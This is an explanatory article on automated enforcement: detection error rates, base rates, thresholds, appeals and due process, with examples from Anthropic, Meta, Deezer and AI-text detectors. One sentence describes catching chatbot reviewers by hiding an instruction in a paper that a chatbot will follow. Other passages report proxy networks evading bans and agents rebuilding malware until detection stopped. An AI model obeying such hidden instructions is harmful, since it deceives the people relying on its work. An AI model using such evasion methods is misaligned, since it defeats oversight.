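# Error rates, appeals and due process when automated systems police automated misconduct

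## What automated enforcement does and how it can go wrong

Automated enforcement is the use of software to detect, judge or penalise rule violations, with or without a person checking. Spam filters are an early form. Such systems now close accounts, remove songs from streaming services, withhold payments and reject academic submissions. Much of what they screen for is automated misconduct, meaning violations that software largely produces or carries out, such as generated spam, fake job applications, bots that play songs to earn royalties and programs that open accounts by the thousand. Enforcement systems miss some violators and penalise some people who did nothing wrong. Those people need a way to find out why they were penalised and to get the decision reversed.

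The digital-rights group EFF argued in 2020 that platforms' pandemic-era reliance on automated moderation should be temporary. By 2026 it had concluded that the practice was permanent and that many of the safeguards civil society had asked for were still not fully in place.

In one case from 2026, both the misconduct and the enforcement relied on software. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude AI models in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI got access anyway through a proxy service, a reseller that opens accounts in bulk and passes other people's requests through them. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests that its customers had typed to its own model, Kimi, to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed the customers Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, the customers thought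 Kimi was answering. Moonshot also saved some of the exchanges to train its own models. Anthropic uses software to find such networks and then bans their accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, of which accounts in these networks were a small part.

### From signal to correction

Enforcement of this kind runs through a series of steps, and a mistake can enter at any of them.

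Automated enforcement begins with a signal, a trace that software can record. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that sent identical patterns of requests, shared payment methods and kept coordinated hours. TuneCore, a company that delivers independent artists' recordings to streaming services, tells artists to watch for sudden spikes in plays, unfamiliar playlists and listeners in unexpected regions. Some signals are much stronger evidence than others. Anthropic also checks uploaded images against databases of known child abuse material by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file. A match is strong evidence that the image is a copy. A spike in plays is much weaker evidence, and TuneCore warns that an unusual increase does not necessarily mean fraud.

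Software then turns the signals into a score, a number for how closely a case resembles a violation. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that are themselves Claude models, several of which run at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of violation. Accuracy depends heavily on what the classifier scores. Anthropic published an example of the kind of prompt the bulk users sent. It asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, and any honest customer might write it. The purpose becomes visible only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Software that scores single requests will miss this pattern, while software that scores whole networks of accounts can catch it but may also flag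 a stranger whose account happens to look connected.

Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which a system flags a case or imposes a penalty. Lowering it catches more violators but also more innocent people. One service may use several thresholds, such as a lower one for warnings and a higher one for bans. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings to the level of violating behaviour across the customer's whole account, so a business could receive a warning for what a few of its users typed.

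Penalties range from a warning to the loss of a livelihood. TuneCore's listed penalties for artificial streaming include subtracting the false plays, withholding royalties, imposing financial charges, removing the release or the artist's other releases, terminating the account and limiting withdrawals. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a classification of AI harms drawn from social media commentary, separates wrongly blocked content from wrongful account bans. That distinction seems right, because a user whose prompt is blocked loses one answer, while a banned user can lose paid subscriptions, conversation histories and access to tools needed for work.

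The next step is notice, which tells the affected person what happened and why. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), on app-based workers in India, describes deactivation messages that consist of one line about a "policy violation" and no evidence. It proposes a notice that a driver accused of fraud could answer, because it names the clause, shows timestamped evidence with sensitive data blurred, states how long the penalty lasts and includes an appeal button and deadline on the same screen.

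An appeal is a request to reconsider a decision. Banned Claude users can appeal by logging in and filling out a form, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused for unusual activity can ask for a review. On other services, support bots keep people from reaching a human, which *Move Fast and Mend Things* counts as a harm in itself.

Correction is a separate step from appeal, because winning an appeal does not automatically restore what the penalty took away, and because a company can correct a mistake that nobody appealed. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that some accounts had been incorrectly suspended because of an issue. It restored them in bulk and then had to deal with the effects on subscriptions and credits. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a log kept by an outage-monitoring service, lists the whole incident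 as lasting under three hours. OpenAI did not explain the cause, so it is unclear whether a detector was at fault.

Appealing early can also prevent a user from benefiting from a later correction. Madbaron (2026), a user of OpenAI's forum, complained in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* that people who waited during a mass suspension got their accounts back, while those who had already appealed and lost stayed banned. OpenAI staff replied that this user's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually, so the complaint may rest on a misunderstanding. But they confirmed that support staff cannot reopen a final appeal decision. Under that rule, anyone whose appeal fails before the company discovers its own error would stay banned.

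### Counting the errors

A false positive is an innocent item, account or person that a system flags as a violation. A false negative is a real violation that the system misses. Suppose a platform screens 1,000 new accounts and 100 of them are fraudulent (these figures are invented).

| | Fraudulent accounts | Innocent accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 (false positives) | 125 |
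| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all screened cases that are real violations, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of real violations that the system flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, 80 of 125, or 64%.

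People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged accounts that are guilty. If a vendor advertises a 5% false-positive rate, that means the system flags one in twenty innocent account holders, not that 95% of the flagged accounts are guilty. In the table, 36% of the flagged accounts are innocent, and that figure changes with the base rate.

No platform has such a table for its own system, because it knows how many accounts it flagged but not which accounts were really fraudulent. The counts also don't show whom the errors affect. Two systems could each produce 45 false positives, but one might scatter them at random while the other concentrates nearly all of them among speakers of a language that was scarce in its training data, a weakness in content moderation that EFF describes. The error profile is a fuller description that covers how many mistakes a system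 makes, what kind they are, whom they affect and how serious they are.

False negatives also harm people. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) reports interviews with merchants and platform workers about buyers who claim refunds using AI-made pictures of supposedly defective goods. One interviewee described a claim that went through the platform's automated chain based on two pictures. When the software misses a fake, an honest merchant can lose the sale. Interviewees asked for a detection tool and for the right to question or reject a claim.

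Their second request was for due process, the procedure owed to someone before or after a penalty, which consists of notice, reasons, a chance to answer and an impartial decision. The term comes from law, where it chiefly restrains governments, but its parts also describe a fair procedure on a private platform, whether or not a statute requires one there. A moderation practitioner quoted in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that mistakes are certain and some may be systematically biased, so a good appeals process is necessary. Another remark in the study was that better detection often does nothing to persuade people that the decisions are better. The study connects this with research on procedural justice, which suggests that people comply more readily with rules when they regard the enforcer as legitimate. A platform can therefore have either accuracy or fair procedure without the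 other.

### Machine origin, violation and responsibility

A flag can mean that something was made by a machine, that it breaks a rule, or that a particular person is responsible for it. Each finding needs its own evidence, and one can be correct while the next is wrong.

On most social media platforms, posting an AI-generated picture is not in itself a violation, so a detector that correctly identifies one has not shown that a rule was broken. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policies of 40 popular platforms in the spring of 2025. Twenty-five said explicitly that their existing rules cover AI-generated content, and only five restricted posting such content when it was otherwise acceptable. Eighteen required or encouraged disclosure, or applied labels themselves, so an unlabelled picture may break a disclosure rule on some platforms.

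The same holds for automation generally. Companies offer programming interfaces so that other people's software can send them requests. Even distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's answers, is a normal technique that AI companies apply to their own models. In the Moonshot case, Anthropic objected to the false accounts, the evasion of its regional limits and the unauthorised copying.

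Music streaming is the clearest example of a violation with no identified culprit. The Dallas Observer reported that a musician named Paterson received an email from her distributor, CD Baby, saying that her album had been flagged for "AI streaming" and that Spotify was removing it. She had no opportunity to dispute this. The assumption was that a playlist carrying one of her songs belonged to a scheme in which bots play tracks on repeat. Even if that was true and the bot plays broke the rules, it is still unclear whether Paterson had anything to do with them. TuneCore tells artists that a promotion company may use bots without a client's knowledge, or a fraudulent playlist may add a song unasked, and that the streaming service may remove the music regardless of the artist's intent.

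Spotify's case for that strictness, as the Dallas Observer puts it, is that if streaming services presumed innocence, bot playlists would flood the platform and an artist who had paid for bots could always plead ignorance. This is a good argument for deleting the false plays and their royalties, since neither was ever legitimately the artist's. It is a weaker argument for removing an album, because a musician cannot control who adds her songs to a playlist. Proof of a violation can be enough to justify stopping or reversing it, but taking anything more from a person should require evidence about that person.

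People who misuse AI also differ in how responsible they are. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network of scam accounts, very likely run from Cambodia, in which some users generated material suggesting human trafficking and forced criminality. OpenAI banned the accounts, and stopping a scam is reason enough to do so, but it also noted that the people conducting such scams can themselves be victims.

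The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, drew similar distinctions for public comments on proposed regulations. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) treats the three kinds of comment in its title as separate management problems. An earlier draft, *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, defines computer-generated comments as those produced by software rather than humans, and "malattributed" comments as those bearing the name of someone who did not submit them. A computer-generated comment is therefore not malattributed if the person named on it chose to submit it, and people can also write malattributed comments by hand.

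### What changes when violations are machine-made

Some enforcement habits from when people broke platform rules by hand work badly against automated misconduct. A ban used to hurt the offender, but it does little to the operator of a proxy network, who replaces each banned account with a new one. Anthropic found that when it banned one pool of accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Harsher bans therefore add less deterrence than they seem to, and the same ban is a serious loss for an innocent customer flagged by mistake, who has no second pool of accounts.

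Nobody can read every request that thousands of coordinated accounts send, so software tends to make the enforcement decision itself. Automation can also spare moderators from viewing some horrific material, which EFF counts as a real benefit. But a person may then review a case only after the penalty, if at all.

Software can also vary a violation faster than investigators can describe it. Anthropic found a studio that built a family of deceptive dating apps and renamed the components in each version so that app stores' similarity checks would not link them. An espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malicious programs whenever a security product detected them, until the detections stopped. A list of known bad items goes out of date quickly against such opponents, so enforcement relies more on patterns of timing, payment and network address. Patterns are harder to describe in a notice,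 and the company has a reason to withhold the details, since a violator could use them to avoid the next ban. A user who can explain a single post will also struggle to explain why their payment details resemble a stranger's.

Automated enforcement can also misidentify who is responsible for a violation. The proxy services open accounts with false names and stolen payment cards, and they use stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to a service. Many of those keys belong to legitimate companies or individuals. Software that traces abuse to the registered holder of a stolen key has found a real violation but identified the victim of the theft as the offender. Checking identities more carefully at sign-up helps, but it moves some of the burden onto honest applicants. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups,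 the routes most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts, so genuine students, researchers and founders must now pass stricter checks too.

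## How base rates and thresholds set the number of wrongful penalties

The number of innocent people a system flags depends on how many innocent people it screens and on its false-positive rate. The share of its flags that are wrong also depends on how many real violators it catches, and therefore on the base rate. One figure can rise while the other falls, so a company that publishes only one can mislead readers about the other.

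### Precision and the base rate

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. Violations make up a fraction b of all screened cases, and the system flags a fraction r of them, so correct flags amount to b × r. Innocent cases make up the remaining 1 − b, and the system flags a fraction f of those. Precision, the correct share of all flags, is therefore:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

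Suppose a hypothetical detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens a million uploads. If 1% of the uploads are violations, it catches 9,500 of the 10,000 violations and wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 innocent uploads. About 49% of its flags are correct, because innocent uploads outnumber violations 99 to one. If 40% of the uploads are violations, about 98% of its flags are correct.

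| | 1% base rate | 40% base rate, same total | 40% base rate, same number of innocent uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10,000 | 400,000 | 660,000 |
| Innocent uploads | 990,000 | 600,000 | 990,000 |
| Violations flagged | 9,500 | 380,000 | 627,000 |
| Innocent uploads flagged | 9,900 | 6,000 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 49% | 98% | 98% |

The last column is the more realistic picture of a flood of machine-made violations, because generated spam mostly adds to honest uploads rather than replacing them. Precision doubles, but the detector wrongly flags the same number of innocent uploads as before, 9,900. In the middle column, where the total stays at a million and honest uploads fall by more than a third, it still wrongly flags 6,000. The wrongly flagged uploaders in both columns may be worse off than they were before the flood, because a reviewer who finds a real violation in 98 cases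 out of 100 has little reason to look hard at the other two.

When violations are rare, lowering the false-positive rate raises precision much more than improving recall does. In the first column, perfect recall would raise precision from 49% to 50%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 91%.

### Where to set the threshold

Moving the threshold changes recall and the false-positive rate together, so the choice comes down to which error does more harm. Suppose an account has probability p of being fraudulent. Let W be the cost of penalising an innocent account holder and M the cost of leaving a fraudulent account alone. A ban then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Banning is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

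p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful ban costs $900 in lost work and subscriptions, and a fraudulent account does $100 of damage, the platform should ban an account only when the probability of fraud is above 900/(900 + 100), or 90%. At 80%, a ban has an expected cost of $180 and inaction one of $80, so the account should stay open. A milder measure justifies a lower threshold, which is the argument for having several thresholds on one service. If an identity check would stop the same fraud and cost an innocent customer $25 of trouble, the platform should require one when the probability is above 25/(25 + 100), or 20%.

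The rule assumes that a ban prevents the $100 of damage. An operator with a second pool of accounts, like the one Anthropic found behind Alibaba's traffic, may continue with little disruption. If a ban prevents only $10 of damage, the threshold rises to about 99%. The threshold also depends on whose costs the platform counts. A company that counts only its own $100 in lost fees from a wrongly banned customer, and ignores the customer's other $800, will set the threshold at 50%.

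p also has to be a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. To convert scores into probabilities, a platform needs to know how often past cases with a given score turned out to be violations, and that frequency changes with the base rate. In the example above, a flag from the same detector means a 98% chance of a violation during the flood and a 49% chance when violations are rare. If a platform automates bans during a flood and keeps the same setting afterwards, it will ban people at a much lower probability of a violation than it intended.

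High average precision does not show that a platform has followed the rule either, because the rule applies to each case. Suppose a platform bans 900 accounts that each have a 95% chance of being fraudulent and 100 that each have a 55% chance. Its precision is 91%, which is above a 90% threshold, but it should not have imposed the 100 bans that were below the threshold. Those bans are expected to hit 45 innocent people, as many as the other 900 combined.

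### Many checks on the same person

A false-positive rate usually describes a single check, but platforms check the same person repeatedly. If each check has a false-positive rate of f and errors are independent, the chance that an innocent user is flagged at least once in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 39% after 500 checks. Someone who posts ten times a week, with each post checked once, reaches 500 checks in less than a year. A chatbot user whose messages each pass through ten classifiers reaches 500 after 50 messages.

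Real errors are seldom independent. Software that misclassifies one post in a dialect will probably misclassify the next one too. Suppose 100,000 innocent users each go through 500 checks at the same 0.1% false-positive rate. That produces 50,000 wrongful flags. If the errors are independent, they reach about 39,000 people, most of them once. If the errors all fall on the same people, 100 users are wrongly flagged at every check and nobody else is flagged.

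Rules that ban a user after several strikes protect innocent users less when errors are correlated. With independent errors, requiring three flags before a ban cuts the share of innocent users affected from 39% to about 1.4%. The requirement protects nobody if errors are fully correlated, since all 100 people reach three strikes by their third post. A platform therefore needs to know how many errors it makes and how they cluster to judge whether a strike system is safe.

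### Meta's wrongful removals

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes the precision of its enforcement. *Precision* (2025) explains the method. Meta samples the content it acted against, in multiple languages, and people label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta estimates precision as the share of the sample labeled violating, and gives a range to allow for sampling error.

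The reviewers apply Meta's own rules, so the figure measures how consistently Meta follows its rules, not whether the rules are good. It covers most, but not yet all, enforcement under those rules. It also counts pieces of content, so it leaves out the wrongful account bans that Constantin (2026) described in July in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*.

A second metric converts the percentage into a count of mistaken removals. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company combines the measured precision for each type of harm with the number of removals, then adds up the results. Meta calculates each type separately because the volumes differ so much. In a quarter, Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam but fewer than 10 million pieces of violence and incitement.

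Suppose Facebook removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 8 million violent posts with 70% precision (the precision figures are invented). Overall precision would be about 94%. Applying that average to the violent posts would give about 450,000 mistaken removals, but the actual number would be 2.4 million. Overall precision mostly reflects the category with the most removals, so people whose posts about a war or a protest disappear can learn little from it about the chance that their own removal was a mistake.

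Meta also notes that removals can rise while precision stays the same, in which case wrongful removals rise in proportion, and it gives adversarial attacks as one possible cause. In the flood example, a surge of violations raised precision and left the number of wrongful flags unchanged, because the example held the false-positive rate fixed. Flat precision during a surge is therefore a bad sign, since it means the system is flagging a larger share of innocent content than before, perhaps because someone lowered a threshold to cope.

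#### One in a thousand and one in ten

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. It also reports that precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. The two error rates are consistent because the first is a share of all content and the second is a share of removed content.

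Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, cites Meta's report of more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. That is about 53 million in three months, or some 570,000 a day. With the precision figures, these counts imply at least 490 million removals in total. Meta says only that users produced "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content. If the total was 200 billion, Meta removed about 245 of every 100,000 pieces, 26 of them wrongly. Wrongful removals would then be well under 0.1% of all content but about one in ten removals.

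Since nearly all content is innocent, the smaller figure is also close to Meta's false-positive rate. That rate is low for a single check, but on the same assumption of 200 billion pieces, an innocent user who posts 500 pieces would have about a 12% chance of having at least one removed, if errors were independent. The one-in-ten figure is the relevant one for a user deciding whether to trust a removal notice.

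Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. The wrongful share of Instagram removals has fallen from as much as 13% to about 8%.

Quarterly averages can also hide a few bad days. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period" of the fourth quarter of 2025. Meta doesn't say how long the period lasted or how many posts were affected. If the usual level were still about 570,000 wrongful removals a day, doubling it for three days would have added 1.7 million but raised the quarter's total by only about 3%. Meta deserves credit for the disclosure, since nobody outside the company could have found the bug in the quarterly figures.

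#### Fewer mistakes or less enforcement

A platform can reduce wrongful removals by removing less. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely more on someone reporting a problem before it acted on less severe violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today, a trade publication, objected that Meta was letting through violations its systems could detect and presenting the result as a success.

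Precision can't settle this dispute because it doesn't measure the violations a system misses. The closest measure Meta publishes is prevalence, an estimate of how much violating material users still see. Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to large language models. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Most other areas held steady. Based on these figures, the critics' charge looks overstated for 2026.

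Measured prevalence can change when reviewers label samples differently, even if the content on the platform does not. It rose in several areas in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed this largely to changes in reviewer training that affected how samples were labelled. Meta has also said that it will use AI tools to help measure prevalence. If the model that measures violations resembles the one that removes them, the two will tend to miss the same violations, which the prevalence figure will then leave out.

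The precision figures may also soon be out of date. In June, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI already did half of Meta's content review and that its share would grow by the end of the year. In late November, Dobler (2026), in *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor*, reported that Meta employees were accusing the AI moderation of wrongful deletions. These accusations are consistent with a precision of 91%, which allows for tens of millions of mistakes a quarter at 2025 volumes, but they make the next published figure worth checking.

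### AI music and streaming fraud on Deezer

The music-streaming service Deezer is in almost exactly the flood situation shown in the table above. *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) describes Deezer's software, which looks for artefacts, traces that music generators leave in the audio and people usually can't hear. Deezer labels the tracks it detects and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists.

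Deezer advertises an accuracy of 99.8% for its detector. Deezer (2026) explained in June that this means the detector may miss about two of every 1,000 AI-generated tracks. This is a recall figure, so it doesn't measure how often human musicians' work is wrongly flagged. Deezer's July announcement puts that false-positive rate at fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks, and *Detect AI music*, a page that offers the software to other companies, likewise gives a rate below 0.01%. All these figures come from Deezer, which sells the detector.

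In January 2026 Deezer was receiving over 60,000 AI tracks a day, roughly 39% of its intake (Deezer, 2026). The later announcements give higher figures, and each figure can be combined with its share of uploads to get a rough count of the other tracks arriving.

| 2026 | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Implied other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| Early June | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
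| June peak | 90,000 | 50% | 90,000 |

The last row is approximate, because Deezer's 90,000 is an average and its "more than 50%" is for peak days. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, repeats both figures for October. AI uploads grew by half while the number of other tracks hardly changed.

The number of wrongly tagged tracks therefore hardly changed either. Deezer's figures imply an upper limit of one in 10,000 of about 90,000 human-made tracks a day, which is nine a day, or some 3,300 a year. With nearly 90,000 correct tags a day, that gives a precision of 99.99%.

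If the true false-positive rate were a hundred times worse, at 1%, Deezer would wrongly tag 900 human-made tracks a day, yet precision would still be 99%. Someone who checked 100 tagged tracks would expect to find one mistake and might find none. With a base rate this high, nobody can verify the claimed error rate by checking tagged tracks alone. Verifying it requires a test on a large set of recordings known to be human-made, preferably run by someone other than the seller.

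Deezer applies the tag to whole albums, which it says further reduces errors, but it does not state how many suspicious tracks it takes to tag an album. The claim would hold if the software needs several. If one were enough, a twelve-track album would face about twelve times a single track's risk of being wrongly tagged.

The consequences of a wrong tag are also growing. Wendel announced a switch, due before the end of 2026, that will let listeners exclude AI-generated music and the related artists from their search results. Billboard uses the detector to identify AI-generated songs in its charts, and Deezer licenses it to other streaming services, distributors and rights organisations. A musician wrongly tagged at Deezer will probably be wrongly tagged at each of these companies too, because their errors are correlated. By the cost rule, a threshold that was reasonable for a label on one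 service may be too low once the same label determines whether people can find the music.

#### If AI origin counted as proof of fraud

A tag marking a track as AI-generated would be a poor fraud detector, even though Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue.

A rule that cut off royalties for every AI-generated track and did nothing else would leave most of the fraud on Deezer in place. AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of all streams on the platform, and 85% of those streams are fraudulent. Fraudulent streams of AI-generated tracks therefore make up between 0.85% and 2.55% of all streams, compared with 8% for fraudulent streams of all music. This means that between about two-thirds and nearly nine-tenths of fraudulent streams went to music that Deezer does not classify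 as AI-generated. The calculation is approximate because it applies the current 1–3% share to the fraud rates for 2025.

The rule would also withhold payment for genuine listening. At least 15% of the streams on AI tracks were not found to be fraudulent, and real people save such music. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Many of them probably didn't know it, since 74% of the streaming users in the accompanying survey thought they had none.

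More uploaders could be wrongly accused than one would infer from the number of streams, because 85% of streams is not 85% of tracks. Ross (2026), in *Deezer says it has demonetised 85% of all AI-generated music*, confused the two by writing that Deezer had cut off payment for 85% of AI-generated tracks. If 100 AI tracks had 1,000 streams between them, bots could have played ten of the tracks 85 times each, while real listeners supplied the other 150 streams across the remaining 90. Fraud would then account for 85% of the streams but touch only 10% of the tracks. The share of fraudulent streams therefore doesn't by itself show that the primary purpose of uploading AI tracks is fraudulent, which Deezer calls evident.

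The 85% figure is partly a result of Deezer already treating AI tracks as suspect, which weakens it as evidence for doing so. Deezer keeps these tracks out of recommendations, which it says drastically limits how many listeners they reach. When genuine streams fall and bot streams don't, the fraudulent share rises. If the tracks in the example had been recommended as usual and had drawn 600 genuine streams instead of 150, the fraudulent share would have been 59%.

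Deezer's detector wrongly tags at most about nine human-made tracks a day, but the tag shows only that a machine made the music, not that the uploader committed fraud. If just one in ten of the 90,000 daily AI tracks came from someone with no intention of cheating, using the tag as proof of fraud would wrongly accuse the uploaders of 9,000 tracks a day, about a thousand times the number of detection errors.

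Deezer doesn't go that far. It withholds royalties only from streams it judges to be manipulated, whether a person or AI made the music. In July it added that it would take down AI tracks used for streaming fraud, along with those that nobody had played for at least six months. The fraud rule requires a finding of fraud as well as a finding of AI origin, which is a safeguard. But the one-in-10,000 error rate covers only the finding of AI origin, and the July announcement gives no error rate for fraud detection. The new penalty also raises the problem Paterson had with her album on Spotify, since an uploader can lose a track over bot plays that someone else arranged.

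## How detectors identify machine-made content and how often they err

Most of what is known about the accuracy of Deezer's music detector comes from Deezer. Researchers outside the industry have tested text detectors far more, with widely different results. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of a set of human-written essays. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial detector flagged none of 9,687 human-written documents. The gap is due partly to better software and partly to differences in which writing each study tested and what it counted as AI use.

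### Four methods of detection

The simplest method is to match a file's fingerprint against a list of known files, as Anthropic does with hashes of abuse images. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* says that search tools such as Google's Image Search and TinEye build the fingerprint from a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns. A person can confirm a match by comparing the two files, and matching seldom flags a file wrongly unless someone listed a file that didn't belong there. Its usual error is to miss machine-made files, because a generator makes a new file at every request and no list contains it yet.

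A trained classifier can judge a new file. Its developer collects human-made and machine-made examples, and software adjusts the classifier until its scores separate the two groups. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* explains that image detectors learn this way to spot digital signals that AI tools leave behind. The developer then tests the classifier on more human-made examples and picks a threshold that flags few of them, often 1%. Instead of training on labelled examples, some text detectors use ready-made language models to measure perplexity, which is how hard a sequence of words is for the model to predict. Machine text tends to have lower perplexity than human text.

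A classifier's score reflects how closely content resembles the examples it was trained on. When content is unlike those examples, the classifier can flag human work as machine-made or miss machine-made work. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained classifiers on 30 features of language, such as vocabulary size and punctuation. On one standard test collection, the classifiers had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.97 out of 1, but they did much worse on other collections and on text from other generators. The features that most influenced the verdicts also differed between collections. In one collection, the human texts came largely from fiction, so a classifier could score well by learning to recognize fiction.

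A threshold set on one kind of text can produce many more false positives on another. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a freely available model from the detection company Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector. Pangram's paid product, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, so detectors from the same company can have very different error rates.

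Some companies plant a mark in advance. A text generator's maker can nudge its word choices towards a secret pattern that software with the key can later look for, and image generators can hide a pattern in the pixels. Content Credentials, an open standard that PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* describes, attaches a tamper-evident record of how someone captured and edited a picture. A research conference can mark chatbot-written reviews by hiding an instruction in a paper that a chatbot will follow and a human reviewer won't notice. Finding a mark is strong evidence of where the content came from, but its absence proves little, because many generators and cameras add no mark and people can remove one. Pudasaini and colleagues note that paraphrasing weakens text watermarks. Marks therefore produce mostly false negatives. Fact-checkers' image tools typically combine them with other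 digital clues, and The Star's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026) reports that these tools still sometimes make errors.

The newest method is to ask a general language model. Desai and colleagues gave each model one document, with no web access, and asked it to list telling features with quotations, then estimate how much of the prose and of the ideas came from AI. The answer is an opinion with reasons, which is useful for due process because an accused writer can check a quotation against the text but can't rebut a bare score.

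The reasons a detector gives can also mislead. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as a sign that the text was older than language models. When it used the same argument on texts that AI had written from human ideas, its accuracy in identifying who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

The error rate depends heavily on the model. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used a cheap model, GPT-5 Nano, as a judge, and it flagged 47% of academic abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. In the test by The New York Times, ChatGPT failed to recognise a fake image it had made moments earlier. Columbia Journalism Review asked several models where news photos came from, and only 14 of 280 answers got the place, date and photographer right. Most of those models are now old, but an enforcer who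 pastes a suspect essay into whatever chatbot is at hand may still be using a weak one.

### The limit on what text can reveal

However good a detector is, it can't separate texts that people and machines are equally likely to write. Schnell sets out the standard result. Let H(x) be the probability that a human writer produces a particular text x, and A(x) the probability that an AI model does. The total variation distance between the two, TV, adds up the differences over all possible texts and halves the sum:

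TV = ½ × Σ |H(x) − A(x)|

It is 0 if people and machines write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. Suppose that half of all texts are human and half are AI. The best possible detector looks at each text and picks the likelier source, so it errs only when the less likely source wrote it. That contributes ½ × min(H(x), A(x)) to the error. Summed over all texts, this comes to:

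smallest possible average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

For an invented example, suppose that there are only three kinds of essay.

| Kind of essay | Share of human essays | Share of AI essays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Polished | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Eccentric | 20% | 0% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 80 points, so the total variation distance (TV) is half of that, 0.4, and the smallest possible average error is 30%. The best detector calls polished essays AI and all others human. It flags 30% of human writers and misses 30% of the AI essays. More training data would not lower the average error.

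An average error treats false positives and misses as equally bad, which an enforcer usually shouldn't. The same distance, TV, also caps how far a detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate. In the example, a detector allowed to flag only 1% of human writers can flag just one polished essay in 30, so it would catch about 2% of the AI essays. If no false positives were allowed, it would catch nothing, because people also write every kind of essay that the AI writes.

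The detector also couldn't be certain about any single essay. If AI wrote half the essays, a polished one has a 70% chance of being AI-written. Schnell points out that this chance reaches 100% only if no human could have written the text, which is a far-fetched claim about ordinary prose.

More evidence can reduce the error. In the example, having two independent essays from the same source reduces the overlap and lowers the smallest possible error from 30% to 24%. Drafts, revision histories or a conversation with the writer may reduce it much further, since this limit applies only to the evidence the detector analyzes. Editing can increase the error. Schnell cites experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues in which paraphrasing made machine text much harder to detect.

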